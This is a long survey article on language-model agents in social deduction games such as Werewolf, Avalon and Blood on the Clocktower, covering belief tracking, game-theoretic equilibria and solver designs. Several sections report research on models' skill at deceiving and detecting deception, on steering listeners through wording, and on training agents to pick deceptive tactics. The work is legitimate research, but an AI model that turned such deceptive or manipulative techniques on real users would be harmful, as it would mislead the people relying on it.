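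Shared mistakes are harder to catch, as early games of Blood on the Clocktower between Claude models show. The models were Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, from 2024 and 2025, and only a few dozen games were read closely. In one, a player called Emily, whose ability had proved she was good, said that a real Investigator always gets true information about her character, even when poisoned. No such rule exists, but three other good players repeated her claim as clear evidence against Susan, who said she was the Investigator, and none of them questioned it in their private reasoning. They won anyway because Susan happened to be the Demon.

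In another game, the Demon argued that an Empath could not have two evil neighbours, because there were only two evil players. But both could have been sitting next to the Empath. Instead of pointing this out, one player gave a complicated answer about characters that register wrongly and players who are drunk, and several others repeated it. They were right to reject the Demon's argument, but nobody noticed that the reply was also wrong. Some errors came from single words. Agents kept doubting that dead players could send messages, although the instructions allowed it, until the instructions called them "ghost players".

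Three players who repeat Emily's rule add no evidence for it. In the informer example, a listener who mistakes a repeated report for an independent one assigns the claim a probability of 84% instead of the correct 57%.

In Mafia experiments, the order of speaking seems to affect how well agents find the mafia. *Communication Shapes Collective Inference in Self-Adapting LLM Societies* (2026) compares a group's judgment with a random vote, and a group that does better has learned something. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* summarises comparisons between agents that stay silent, speak at the same time or speak in turn. Speaking at the same time helped agents find the mafia in all nine group compositions tested, with 8 to 46 players. Speaking in turn removed most of the gain. A likely reason is that later speakers repeat earlier ones, though the comparison alone doesn't prove it. Agents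 in a group of 70 who read eight statements a day did worse than silent ones, so more talk didn't always help.

### Making agents write out several worlds

Clocktower Radio is designed to keep agents from settling on one story too early. Its program offers each model only the actions allowed at that moment, which prevents some mistakes, such as voting before anyone has been nominated. The agent's memory can still introduce others. To imitate human forgetting, the program makes each model condense the game's history into a fixed-size summary, and condense it again at the end of each day. An agent that leaves out who made a claim, or when, can't get that information back.

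The models at first treated the game more like a story to tell than a puzzle to solve. The site's designers therefore required them to write down evidence that they had considered several worlds before acting. In the game that Harper won, for example, an agent would have had to compare at least two:

- Harper is the Investigator, and Alex was the Baron.
- Harper is the Demon, and Alex was the Baron and agreed to be accused.

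The Undertaker's report fits both, so it doesn't show which is correct. An agent can see this if it writes both down, but if it writes down only the first, it has no reason to look further.

Clocktower Radio reports that play "improved significantly across the board" after this change, including for models that already reason at length before they answer. It gives no figures, so we can't tell how large the improvement was or whether the models got better at finding liars, at lying or at both. Writing down worlds also helps only if the list includes the true one. If a minion has volunteered to die and the model doesn't consider that possibility, every world it compares will be false.

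### Do models lie better than they detect lies?

*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models are better at deceiving than at noticing deception. Eight agents played Werewolf as four Villagers, two Werewolves, a Seer and a Doctor, who protects one player each night. After every statement, the speaker privately labelled it honest or deceptive, and the other players judged it too. The Werewolves won 70 of the 100 games, the Villagers won 10, and 20 ended without a winner.

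According to the paper's summary, observers were right 72% of the time when they called a statement deceptive, but they caught only 48% of the deceptive statements, and their overall accuracy was 52%. The detailed counts give 77%, 57% and 57% instead. The 72% and 77% are weak evidence of skill because speakers had labelled most of their statements as deceptive. An observer who called every statement deceptive would have been right 72% of the time by the detailed counts. The observers flagged 57% of the deceptive statements and 44% of the honest ones, so they could barely tell the two apart.

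The evidence that the models lied well is weaker. The paper reports that Werewolves deceived in 31% of turns, but its table counts 56 of their 74 statements as deceptive, or 76%. Villagers labelled 107 of their 150 statements as deceptive, although they have little reason to lie. Leaving out relevant information counts as deception, so the label covers much ordinary caution. The labels also don't identify honest mistakes, because speakers who are unknowingly wrong will call their statements honest.

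The Werewolves' success also depended on the setup. *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) used the same game software with ten players, no Seer and GPT-4.1 in every role, and the village won all 11 games. Mittal then replaced one Villager with a Jester, who wins if the group votes it out and so tries to look suspicious. The village then won only 35% of games, the Jester 58% and the Werewolves 8%. This suggests that the village had been winning by voting out whoever looked most suspicious, which works only while nobody wants to look that way. Werewolves know who their partners are, so they should recognise any other suspicious player as a possible Jester. GPT-4.1's Werewolves still helped vote out the Jester on the first day in 60% to 70% of the main games, which lost them the game.

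In newer tests, models could pick up some signs of a player's side. Cui and colleagues gave five language models single statements from Chinese Werewolf games and asked whether a wolf or a villager had made them. The judges first saw two labelled examples from each side, taken from other games by the same model. They were right 60.8% to 70.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Wolves used more words expressing certainty than villagers did, but also more words expressing uncertainty, so neither is a simple sign of lying. The judges guessed only the speaker's side, and nobody checked whether the statements were true.

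In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao (2026) asked GPT-4 Turbo to find the mafia in transcripts of 35 games played by GPT-4o and 28 played by humans. GPT-4 Turbo did worse on the GPT-4o games, which Kao takes as a sign that the models blended in better. The same result could arise if GPT-4o's innocent players also sounded more alike than human ones do.

*Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how a single accusation changes a listener's beliefs. The study took 1,224 messages from Werewolf games between language models and showed each one to 40 open-weight models with up to 120 billion parameters. Each model played a villager and rated the accuser and the accused from −3 (surely a villager) to +3 (surely a wolf) before reading the message. Afterwards, it reported how much each rating had changed.

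| Listener's view of the accuser | Accuser is a villager: change for the accused | Accuser is a wolf: change for the accused |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | +0.94 | +0.96 |
| Neutral | +0.71 | +0.53 |
| Distrusted | +0.33 | +0.14 |

Trusted wolves were as persuasive as trusted villagers. A listener who trusts two people equally should give equal weight to equally good arguments, so the models' mistake was trusting the wolf. On average, accusations from distrusted wolves still moved the models slightly in the direction the wolf wanted, which is harder to defend. Models with at least 30 billion parameters did better. After a distrusted wolf accused someone, they became a little less suspicious of the accused (−0.12) and more suspicious of the accuser (+0.47).

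Accusing someone also made the accuser look more innocent, so a wolf could gain trust while casting suspicion on a villager. After a direct accusation, the models' view of an accuser who was really a wolf shifted by −0.34 on average, towards the village side. Among the largest models, the shift was only −0.08. Yang and colleagues didn't test the strongest commercial models, which may resist such accusations better.

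## Deciding what to say when speech reveals information

An accusation changes how listeners see the accuser as well as the accused. Other claims also change what listeners believe about the game and reveal something about what the speaker knows. Because allies and enemies hear the same words, a player has to choose a statement as they would a move, by working out how each listener will respond.

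### Merlin's dilemma

In Avalon, Merlin has to share what he knows about the evil players without letting the Assassin identify him. If w is the chance that good completes three quests and a is the chance that the Assassin then finds Merlin, good wins with probability

w · (1 − a).

Clearer hints from Merlin increase both w, the chance that good completes the quests, and a, the chance that the Assassin then identifies him. In the five-player game, a Merlin who gives no hints leaves good with at most a 30% chance of completing the quests. The Assassin then has to guess among three players, so good wins at most about 20% of the time. A Merlin who openly names the evil players may get the quests completed, but the Assassin is then certain to find him. The best possible result is 67%, which Carminati and colleagues calculated for players who can send private messages. In that case, w is 1 and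 a is 1/3.

Public hints are a problem because the Assassin can read them better than the Servants. Suppose Alice is Merlin, Bob and Carol are Servants, Eve is a Minion and Dave is the Assassin. Before the first quest, each player names one suspect. Merlin names an evil player, the Servants name anyone at random, and the evil players name a good player at random. Alice names Dave, and Bob tries to work out what this means.

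| Alice's role, as far as Bob knows | Probability | Chance that she names Dave and he is evil | Chance that she names Dave and he is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merlin | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| The other Servant | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| Evil | 1/2 | 0 | 2/9 |
| Overall | | 12.5% | 13.2% |

Alice's hint lowers Bob's estimate of the chance that Dave is evil from 50% to 49%, so Bob learns almost nothing. Dave learns much more, because he knows who is evil and can check every answer. A good player who names another good player can't be Merlin, and each Servant has a 50% chance of making that mistake. On average, one round of answers raises Dave's chance of finding Merlin from 33% to 58%, and a second raises it to 77%. Bob can learn more by comparing everyone's answers over several rounds, but Dave hears those answers too.

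A first-order belief is about the hidden facts, such as Dave's belief that Alice is probably Merlin. A second-order belief is about someone else's belief, such as Alice's estimate of how strongly Dave suspects her. Merlin needs little first-order reasoning about who is evil, because he learns this from the game. He mostly needs second-order reasoning to predict what the Assassin will conclude from each thing he might say. The reasoning can go further levels up, since if Dave expects Merlin to hide, he may start to suspect a good player who seems unusually ignorant.

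Early language-model agents often skipped this step. *Avalon's Game of Thoughts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that was prompted to think step by step while playing Merlin. It objected to a team by announcing that it was Merlin and knew the team included an evil player. The researchers then had agents privately guess everyone's role, draft a speech, consider how players in the other roles would take it, and revise it. With the ChatGPT and Claude models of the time, removing either the guesses or the check on other players' reactions lowered the agents' success rate. GPT-4, used as a judge, also rated the revised speeches as giving less away, though this doesn't show that they would have fooled an Assassin.

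Servants can protect Merlin by acting as decoys, pretending to have hidden information so that the evil players mistake them for Merlin. *AvalonBench* (2023), a test environment for language models, describes this tactic as common. In the example above, a decoy who guesses at random will name a good player half the time, and Dave will then immediately rule the decoy out as Merlin. The tactic should work better later in the game, when the Servants know from failed quests which players to suspect.

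In Ellawela's games between GPT-5.1 agents, the Assassin's success seems to have depended on how long the agents were allowed to reason. At the lowest reasoning setting, in games with five to ten players, the Assassin found Merlin in 5 of 25 attempts, compared with about six expected from blind guessing. In five-player games at the medium and high settings, the Assassin found Merlin in all but one of seven or eight attempts, which blind guessing would achieve less than 1% of the time. All the agents in a game had the same setting, so extra reasoning seems to have helped the Assassin find Merlin more than it helped Merlin hide. But there were few attempts, and in a third set of five-player games at the lowest setting, the Assassin succeeded in two of three.

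*The Stackelberg Speaker* presents a training method that treats each speech as a move. The agent lists three replies it wants from the next player and three it doesn't. A separate model estimates how likely each reply is after a given speech, and training rewards wording that makes the wanted replies more likely and the unwanted ones less likely. In 500 Avalon games, this raised a simple agent's win rate on the evil side from 16.0% to 30.9%, but on the good side only from 70.5% to 73.1%. The method considers only the next speaker, but Merlin also has to think about the Assassin, who may be sitting elsewhere and say nothing.

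### A three-player game without discussion

In One Night, speech can also change what listeners believe about their own role. Jin and colleagues studied this in a tiny version of the game. Players 1 and 2 are Werewolves, Player 3 is the Robber, and everyone knows which roles are in play. At night the Robber can keep its card or swap it with either Werewolf's, and then all three players vote. Each player scores 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, based on their final role.

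The researchers looked for perfect Bayesian equilibria. In such an equilibrium, every player does the best it can given its beliefs, and the beliefs follow from the players' strategies by Bayes' rule. When the players can't talk, one equilibrium works like this:

- The Robber takes one of the two Werewolf cards at random and votes for the player it took it from.
- The two original Werewolves vote for each other.

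The player who lost their card now has the Robber card and receives two votes, so they die. No Werewolf dies, and the two players with Werewolf cards win. The original Robber therefore always wins, for an expected payoff of 1, while each original Werewolf wins half the time, for an expected payoff of 0.

Werewolves should vote for each other, which may seem odd. The table shows Player 1's payoffs if the other two players follow the equilibrium.

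| What the Robber did | Player 1 votes for Player 2 | Player 1 votes for the Robber |
|---|---|---|
| Took Player 1's card | Player 1 dies and loses: −1 | Player 1 dies and loses: −1 |
| Took Player 2's card | Player 2 dies and Player 1 wins: 1 | Everyone has one vote, scored as a draw: 0 |
| Average | 0 | −1/2 |

If the Robber took Player 1's card, Player 1 loses whatever it does. Its vote matters only if the Robber took Player 2's card. Player 2 has then joined the village, so Player 1 should help vote Player 2 out.

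The Robber is safe because the Werewolves think it has swapped. If they knew it had kept its card, they would both vote for it and win. The swap doesn't have to be random, though. If the Robber always took Player 1's card, Player 2 would know that it was still a Werewolf and that the Robber was its new partner. Player 2 and the Robber would then both vote for Player 1, and the Robber would still win.

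### The same game with discussion

Now suppose the Robber can speak before the vote. Jin and colleagues assume that after it speaks, both Werewolves assign probability α to the Robber having kept its card, β to it having taken Player 1's card and γ to it having taken Player 2's. In the simplest case, the Werewolves think both swaps are equally likely, so β and γ are each (1 − α)/2.

Let q be the probability that each Werewolf votes for the Robber. The Robber's result depends on how many of them do:

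- If neither does, the Robber wins.
- If exactly one does, the Robber wins half the time, and otherwise every player has one vote and the game is a draw.
- If both do, the Robber dies and loses.

These results are the same whether or not the Robber swapped, provided that it votes sensibly for its final side. It wins with probability (1 − q)² + q(1 − q), which equals 1 − q, and it loses with probability q². Its expected payoff is therefore

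1 − q − q².

The next step is to find q, the probability that Player 2 votes for the Robber. Player 1 can compare voting for the Robber with voting for Player 2. If the Robber kept its card, it votes for the two Werewolves equally often.

| What the Robber did | Player 1's belief | Gain from voting for the Robber instead of Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Kept its card | α | 1/2 + q |
| Took Player 1's card | β | q |
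| Took Player 2's card | γ | −(1 + q) |

Since β and γ are equal, the average gain is α(1/2 + q) − β. Jin and colleagues look for an equilibrium in which the Werewolves sometimes vote one way and sometimes the other. A player will only mix like this if both votes are equally good, so the gain has to be zero. Setting it to zero and replacing β with (1 − α)/2 gives

q = (1 − 2α) / 2α.

| Belief that the Robber kept its card (α) | Chance that each Werewolf votes for the Robber (q) | Robber's payoff | Each Werewolf's payoff, by its own beliefs |
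|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 1 | −0.50 |
| 2/5 | 1/4 | 0.69 | −0.28 |
| 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.25 | −0.08 |
| 1/4 | 1 | −1 | 0.25 |

In these equilibria, the Robber's payoff depends only on α. Jin and colleagues conclude that the Robber should convince the Werewolves that there is a 50% chance it kept its card, whatever it really did. They see this as evidence that discussion is crucial in One Night, because it changes the beliefs that determine the payoffs.

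### Weaknesses in the argument

Without discussion, the Robber's equilibrium payoff in this game is already 1, the highest possible, so talking can only lower it or leave it unchanged.

The mixed equilibrium isn't the only one either. Player 1's gain from voting for the Robber, α(1/2 + q) − β, grows with q, so each Werewolf has more reason to vote for the Robber if its partner is likely to do the same. This produces three cases:

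- If α is below 1/4, each Werewolf does better by voting for the other, and the Robber always wins.
- If α is above 1/2, each does better by voting for the Robber, who always loses.
- If α is between 1/4 and 1/2, there are three equilibria. The Werewolves may both vote for each other, both vote for the Robber, or mix their votes as above. The Robber's payoff is 1 in the first case and −1 in the second, and it follows the table in the third.

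Aiming for α = 1/2 is therefore risky. At exactly 1/2 the Robber might win every game, but if it is slightly too convincing, it will lose every game. Making the Werewolves fairly sure that the Robber did swap would be safer, because the Robber always wins when α is below 1/4.

The table also shows that, counterintuitively, the Werewolves vote for the Robber less often as they become more confident that it kept its card. In a mixed equilibrium, each Werewolf's q has to keep its partner indifferent. A higher α makes the partner more willing to vote for the Robber, so q has to be lower to offset this. Real players have no obvious reason to settle on this equilibrium.

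A more basic problem is that the analysis doesn't explain where α comes from. In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, beliefs have to follow from the players' strategies, but here the Werewolves' beliefs after the speech are assumed. The solution covers only the vote, not the Robber's choice at night, what the Robber might say, or how the Werewolves would interpret it.

If these steps were included, the speech might have no effect. The Robber wants the Werewolves to hold the same belief whatever it did at night, so it would make the same speech in every case. Werewolves who understood this would ignore the speech and base α on how often Robbers swap. The Robber could still produce α = 1/2 without the speech by keeping its card half the time, since its payoff doesn't depend on its night action.

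The equilibria also depend on how ties are scored. Jin and colleagues count a draw when each player receives one vote, but under the winning conditions they list, nobody dies and the Werewolves win. If this counts as a Werewolf win, the 0 in the table for the game without discussion becomes a 1, and Player 1 gets an average of 0 whichever way it votes. The original equilibrium still holds, but there is now another in which both Werewolves vote for the Robber, who always loses.

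The example does still show that a Werewolf's best vote depends on whether it thinks the Robber took its card.

### Distance from equilibrium

Jin and colleagues also had language-model agents play the three-player game and measured how close they came to an equilibrium. Their measure, NashConv, adds up how much each player could gain by switching to its best strategy while the others kept theirs:

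NashConv = Σ (player's best possible payoff − player's actual payoff).

NashConv is the total that players could gain by each switching alone, so it is zero in an equilibrium. For example, suppose the Robber keeps its card and votes for either Werewolf at random, while the Werewolves vote for each other. The Robber wins, so it has nothing to gain. Each Werewolf loses, but if one of them voted for the Robber instead, its payoff would rise from −1 to −1/2. NashConv is therefore 1/2 + 1/2 + 0 = 1. If both Werewolves switched together, they would each gain 2, but NashConv only counts changes by one player at a time.

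The agents ran on GPT-4 and Gemini models from 2023, and each setup played 30 games. Agents that could discuss the game were further from equilibrium, as measured by NashConv, than the same agents without discussion. Having the agent pick a discussion tactic reduced this distance, and a trained tactic selector reduced it more than prompting the model to choose.

Unsurprisingly, discussion made the game harder for the agents. Besides choosing a night action and a vote, they had to decide what to say and how much to believe, and a mistake in either could lead to a bad vote.

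A low NashConv doesn't necessarily mean that an agent plays well. Gemini agents had a lower NashConv than GPT-4 agents, but Jin and colleagues read the games and found that Gemini's Werewolves were more likely to both vote for the Robber. The Robber then loses whatever it does, so it can't gain by changing its strategy and adds nothing to NashConv. The Gemini agents may simply have moved towards the equilibrium that is worst for the Robber.

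### Choosing a story and sticking to it

In a longer game, each claim also limits what a player can plausibly say later. A player who keeps changing its story looks like a liar, but one who never changes it may be left defending a claim that others have already disproved. Eger and Martens (2019), in *A Study of AI Agent Commitment in One Night Ultimate Werewolf*, built agents that handled the choice between keeping and changing a story in three ways, and had people play against them.

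The agents didn't use language models. They used dynamic epistemic logic, a formal way of describing how events change what each player considers possible. Each agent keeps a list of possible worlds:

- When it looks at a card, it deletes the worlds that don't match.
- When another player may have moved cards, it adds a world for each possible move.
- When someone makes a statement, it keeps all its worlds but gives less weight to those that contradict the statement. The reasoning is that most players are on the village side and usually benefit from telling the truth.

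An agent's confidence in a claim is the share of the total weight on worlds where the claim is true. The agent can also estimate other players' confidence in a claim, and it uses this second-order belief to plan what to say. For example, a Werewolf might want to convince another player that it is a Villager. The agent plans a series of statements for each goal in a list of such goals, then chooses the goal it expects to achieve best.

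With this method, agents benefit from repeating themselves. Suppose that a listener considers four worlds equally likely, that you are a Villager in two of them, and that each statement halves the weight of the worlds that contradict it. If you say that you are a Villager, the listener's confidence that you are one rises from 50% to 67%. If you say it again, it rises to 80%, although you have given no new evidence. Eger and Martens note that adding supporting statements always improves a plan, so the agents plan to keep talking until the game ends.

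The three types of agent differed in when they changed their plans:

| Type | When it changes its plan | Typical number of changes per game |
|---|---|---|
| Capricious | Whenever another plan looks best at the moment | 2 to 4 |
| Balanced | Only if a new plan looks better than the old one did when the agent chose it | 1 to 2 |
| Fanatical | Never | 0 |

Each person played with four agents of the same type. The discussion lasted seven turns, and in each turn a player could choose one statement or question from a fixed list. The researchers used three starting situations in which roles could change. In the first, the person began as a Werewolf but could lose the card. In the second, the person began as the Seer and could become a Werewolf. In the third, the person was the Rascal, who can swap the cards of the players on either side, and sat between a Werewolf and an Insomniac.

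Seventy-one people finished at least one game and rated the agents. The three types received similar average ratings for how sensible, skilled and enjoyable they were, with no statistically significant differences, but the spread of the answers differed. People tended to believe either all of a fanatical agent's statements or none of them, while balanced agents had fewer games at either extreme. Capricious agents rarely played a game in which every statement made sense.

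This pattern fits how the agents worked. A fixed story is convincing until something contradicts it, and in One Night another player's night action can do that at any time. The balanced agents avoided some of the worst performances but also missed some of the best.

People described two other problems in their written comments, which came from 21 to 26 people for each type of agent. Eight people complained that the fanatical agents ignored their questions, compared with four for the balanced agents and three for the capricious ones. People also mentioned confusing votes nine times for the capricious agents, seven times for the balanced ones and once for the fanatical ones. The agents voted according to their estimates of who had which card. They hadn't fully shared these estimates, so their votes could look unrelated to what they had said.

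The study measured people's impressions, so it doesn't show which type wins most often. The fixed list of statements removed much of the difficulty that language-model agents face, because an agent couldn't give itself away through careless wording.

### A player who wants to look guilty

Most players in these games want to seem innocent, but the Jester in Mittal's version of Werewolf wins only if the group votes it out. It therefore has to look like a werewolf to the villagers without looking like a Jester to the werewolves, who lose if it wins and so might protect it from the vote. This is hard for the same reason as Merlin's task. The werewolves know their partners, so they can tell that the Jester is acting, just as the Assassin can tell when a good player's suspicions are correct.

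Mittal ran 60 games with three models, using one model for all ten players in each game. In half of the games, the Jester could read the model's notes on what had worked in earlier games.

| Model | Jester's wins without notes | Jester's wins with notes | Games in which werewolves voted for the Jester on day one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 60–70% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 20–30% |
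| Llama-3.3-70B | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 30–40% |

Overall, the Jester won 33 games (55%), the village won 37% and the werewolves won 8%. The prompts had warned the villagers, the Doctor and the werewolves not to vote someone out just for looking suspicious, since that player might be the Jester, but the models often failed to apply this rule.

GPT-4.1's werewolves did worst. They helped vote out the Jester on the first day in 13 of 20 games and killed it at night in another 6. Mittal counts the night kills as self-sabotage too, because they use up a kill without bringing the werewolves closer to outnumbering the village. That seems too harsh, since killing the Jester also removes the risk that the group will vote it out.

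Mittal then tested whether the werewolves could have recognised the Jester from the discussion. DeepSeek-V3.1 read the public transcripts of 54 games and guessed the hidden roles. It identified Villagers 84% of the time but the Jester only 25% of the time, the same as random guessing among the four roles. Mittal concludes that the transcripts contain nothing that separates a Jester from a werewolf. This is a strong conclusion to draw from one model's guesses, and the werewolves already know their partners, so they did not need to tell a Jester from a werewolf.

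The werewolves stopped voting for the Jester after the first few days, which Mittal takes as a sign that they had noticed their mistake. But they may not have learned anything. A game ends when the group votes out the Jester, so the data for later days come only from games in which this hadn't happened.

Across the 60 games, the number of statements the Jester made didn't correlate with winning. But staying silent on the first day was a problem for GPT-4.1. Players bid for the chance to speak, and in all seven games that GPT-4.1's Jester lost, it had bid too low to speak that day.

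The notes suggest how well each model understood the Jester's position. Of DeepSeek's notes, 71% were about imitating a werewolf, and 15% distinguished between looking like a werewolf and looking like a villager. One of these advised the Jester to vote against someone other than the main suspect, to seem to be protecting a werewolf, but only after the group had voted out the main suspect. Only 5% of GPT-4.1's notes made this distinction, and none of Llama's did.

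DeepSeek's Jester also improved the most with notes, and Mittal sees a connection. The evidence is thin, because each win rate comes from ten games, and results from such small samples can be unstable. GPT-4.1's Jester, for example, did slightly worse with notes in the main games, where the same player name always had the Jester's role. In a larger test that assigned roles at random in every game, it won 63% of 32 games without notes and 93% of 30 games with them.

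## Methods for tracking beliefs and training agents

Notes from earlier games helped some of Mittal's agents, but the model still has to work out each player's role. Some researchers give that task to a separate program, so the language model only has to talk. Others leave both tasks to the model and change its prompts or training.

### DeepRole

DeepRole, a program that Serrino and colleagues built in 2019, played five-player Avalon without conversation. Jin and colleagues describe it as combining counterfactual regret minimisation, neural networks and a deduction step.

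Counterfactual regret minimisation works by repeated self-play. After each pass through the game, the program calculates, for every information state, how much better each of the other actions would have done, which is that action's regret. On the next pass, the program chooses actions with a high total regret more often. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average strategy approaches an equilibrium. Avalon has more than two players, so this guarantee doesn't hold.

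The neural networks estimate the chances of winning from a given position, so the program doesn't have to follow every line of play to the end. The deduction step handles the quest cards that players hand in secretly. For example, if a two-person quest returns two Fail cards, the program can rule out every arrangement of roles in which either member is good.

*CSP4SDG* excludes DeepRole from its comparisons because DeepRole ignores dialogue, needs separate engineering for each set of rules, and learns to win games rather than to identify each player's role.

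### GRAIL, an agent with a graph for its beliefs

GRAIL, the agent that Rahimirad and colleagues built, does take part in the conversation. It plays on the good side in six-player Avalon without Merlin or any other special role. It keeps its beliefs in a factor graph, a network that connects unknown facts (here, whether each player is evil) to the rules and evidence that bear on them. On each turn, GRAIL works as follows:

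1. A neural network reads the record of teams, votes and quest results and estimates how likely each other player is to be evil. It learned this from over 100,000 online games without their chat, though 2,500 to 5,000 games would have been enough.
2. The language model reads the chat and says whether the belief about each player should be higher, lower or the same. The program turns this into a shift away from 50%, which is close to zero early in the game and grows later. The researchers didn't ask for probabilities because language models often handle numbers badly.
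3. The graph combines these estimates with the rule that exactly two players are evil.
4. The agent proposes or approves a team only if every member is more likely to be good than evil, and the language model writes a message based on the beliefs.

To illustrate the third step, suppose you are good and the estimated chances of being evil are 60% for Alice and Bob, 50% for Carol, and 30% for Dave and Erin. You can score each possible evil pair by multiplying the odds of its two members. Alice and Bob score 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, and Alice and Carol score 1.5 × 1 = 1.5. For each player, GRAIL then compares the best pair that includes them with the best pair that doesn't. Carol's best pair scores 1.5 and the best pair without her scores 2.25, so her chance of being evil becomes 1.5 / (1.5 + 2.25), or 40%.

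Unlike judging players separately, this method won't lead the agent to approve a team that is certain to contain an evil player, because every member can fall below 50% only if the most likely evil pair includes none of them. But even the most likely pair may be improbable. In the example, Alice and Bob have only about a 25% chance of being the evil pair. GRAIL would approve a team of you, Carol and Dave, which has a 60% chance of containing an evil player, compared with 70% for a random three-person team that includes you.

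Rahimirad and colleagues had teams of four good agents play against teams of two evil agents for 20 games per pairing. ReCon is the prompting method described earlier, in which agents draft a speech and then consider how others will take it. The table shows how often the good side won.

| Good team | Against ReCon | Against DeepSeek-R1 | Against o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAIL, running on GPT-4.1 | 45% | 70% | 90% |
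| DeepSeek-R1 | 35% | 70% | 90% |
| ReCon, running on GPT-4.1 | 15% | 50% | 25% |
| o4-mini | 5% | 25% | 50% |

GRAIL won only two more games than DeepSeek-R1, but it generated less than a tenth as much text. Most of its performance came from the graph. It won 75% of games without the language model's judgments, even when an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the messages. Removing the graph sharply worsened results for smaller models.

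GRAIL was less good at convincing others. Replacing one of four ReCon agents with GRAIL raised the average win rate only from 20% to 23%, while replacing all four raised it to 68%. Rahimirad and colleagues acknowledge that GRAIL often fails to present its reasoning persuasively.

They also tested GRAIL against people, mostly to see how it would handle less predictable opponents. Two people played the evil side, and one person played on the good side with three agents. The participants were novices and didn't know that any of the players were AI. The good side won 10 of 15 games with GRAIL and 4 of 15 with o4-mini agents. A difference this large would arise by chance about 5% of the time. Participants rated GRAIL's suggestions as more helpful than those of the human on the good side. They excluded DeepSeek-R1, the closest rival in the earlier games, because of delays and reliability problems.

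These win rates depend as much on how the evil players played as on GRAIL. Under perfect play with private messages, the good side wins only 33% of six-player games without special roles, according to Carminati and colleagues. Evil players who lose two thirds of their games are therefore making serious mistakes. People still deceived better than the models did, since GRAIL's beliefs about them stayed less certain until the end of the game.

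### A solver that treats facts and claims differently

*CSP4SDG* needs no training on past games. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, reads the record of a game and turns it into four kinds of constraint:

- **Evidence** fixes a role. When the mafia kills a player at night, for example, that player must have been innocent.
- **Phenomena** limit the possible roles. A quest with one Fail card must have had at least one evil member.
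- **Assertions** are explicit claims, such as "I am Percival".
- **Hypotheses** are weaker signs, such as a vote or a vague suspicion.

The solver lists every assignment of roles to players and deletes those that break a piece of evidence or a phenomenon. It then gives each remaining assignment a score,

score = wᵏ · (1 + Σ h),

where k is the number of assertions that are true under the assignment, w is a large weight, and Σ h adds up the small weights of the hypotheses that fit it. Dividing each score by the total gives the probabilities.

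Suppose three assignments remain and w is 10. The first fits Carol's claim to be Percival and a suspicion with weight 0.2, so it scores 12. The second fits only the claim and scores 10, and the third fits only the suspicion and scores 1.2. Their probabilities are 52%, 43% and 5%. The weight of a claim doesn't depend on who makes it, so a liar gets as much credit as an honest player unless the lie conflicts with a fact or another claim.

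The researchers tested the solver on recorded games between people. After each round, it assigned a probability to every possible role for every player. The table shows the average probability it assigned to the correct role when it used all four kinds of constraint and reasoned from the position of an ordinary good player.

| Games | Random guessing | GPT-4o-mini | Solver | GPT-4o-mini with the solver's answer |
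|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avalon, 21 games | 33% | 13% | 60% | 12% |
| Mafia, 44 games | 69% | 56% | 74% | 70% |

The language model did worse than random guessing, so beating it isn't impressive. Larger models such as GPT-4.1 did about as badly in the Avalon games, but all of these models date from 2024 or 2025. The solver's margin over random guessing is better evidence, though most of that margin came from hard facts. In the Avalon games, facts alone gave 56%, and everything the players said and did added only four percentage points.

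GPT-4o-mini also had trouble using correct information. A mafia member knows everyone's role, but in this position the model gave the correct roles an average probability of only 59%. Adding the solver's answer, which was entirely correct, raised the average to 89%.

### What would have to change if roles could be swapped

All three programs assume that each player keeps one role for the whole game. For One Night, they would have to track the possible versions of the night, including who was dealt which card and who moved which cards. A computer can easily list all the versions, but the way these programs handle evidence would need bigger changes.

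In the hard deal, Player 5 hears that the Seer saw a Werewolf in front of Player 4 and that Player 1, the Robber, swapped cards with Player 4. If the solver assumes each player has one fixed role, both claims are consistent with Player 1 being the Robber and Player 4 being a Werewolf. It would then suspect Player 4, who is on the village side after the swap. If it instead scores full sequences of night actions, suspicion shifts to Player 1, by an amount that depends on how much weight it gives to players' claims.

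| Weight of each claim | Player 1 holds a Werewolf card | Player 4 holds a Werewolf card |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (claims ignored) | 26% | 26% |
| 10 | 36% | 28% |
| 100 | 83% | 9% |

The largest weight works best here because both reports are true, but it would also make the solver assign a high probability to a matching story from two liars. Giving all claims the same weight is a particular weakness in One Night because some claims go against the speaker's interest, such as a Robber admitting to taking a Werewolf card, and others serve it, such as a Werewolf claiming to be a Villager.

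In One Night, GRAIL would lose its best evidence, because its neural network was trained on teams, votes and quests, and the game has nothing similar before the final vote. Its beliefs would depend on how the language model, the weaker of its two parts, interprets the conversation. The graph would also need a variable for the agent's own final role, which GRAIL currently treats as known. DeepRole would need new networks, trained to estimate each player's chance of winning with their final role.

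### Six discussion tactics

In Jin and colleagues' One Night agent, the language model writes down its own beliefs, without a separate belief program. The component that chooses a discussion tactic picks from six options. The agent can offer evidence, accuse someone or defend someone, and can do each honestly or deceptively. An honest tactic is consistent with what the speaker knows or believes.

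To train this component, the researchers had GPT-4 play 120 games, three on each of 40 deals. Each game had 15 speeches, which gave 1,800 examples. A separate model turned each situation, meaning the discussion so far and the speaker's beliefs, into a list of 1,536 numbers. The training method, conservative Q-learning, estimates how well each tactic works in each situation. It lowers its estimates for tactics that rarely appear in the records, because there is little data to correct an overestimate.

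Each speech counted as 1 if the speaker's side won, −1 if it lost, and 0 if the game was drawn, so a clever speech in a lost game counted against its tactic. Role swaps add more noise because the result depends on the speaker's final role, while the component receives only what the speaker has seen. If a Villager unknowingly becomes a Werewolf and then helps the village win with an honest speech, the speech counts as a failure.

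The researchers then tested five versions of the agent, all running on Gemini, in one seat at a five-player table. The other four players wrote down beliefs but had no tactics.

| Version | Writes down beliefs | How it chooses a tactic | Wins against Gemini players | Wins against GPT-4 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | No | No tactic | 40% | 30% |
| Belief only | Yes | No tactic | 40% | 32% |
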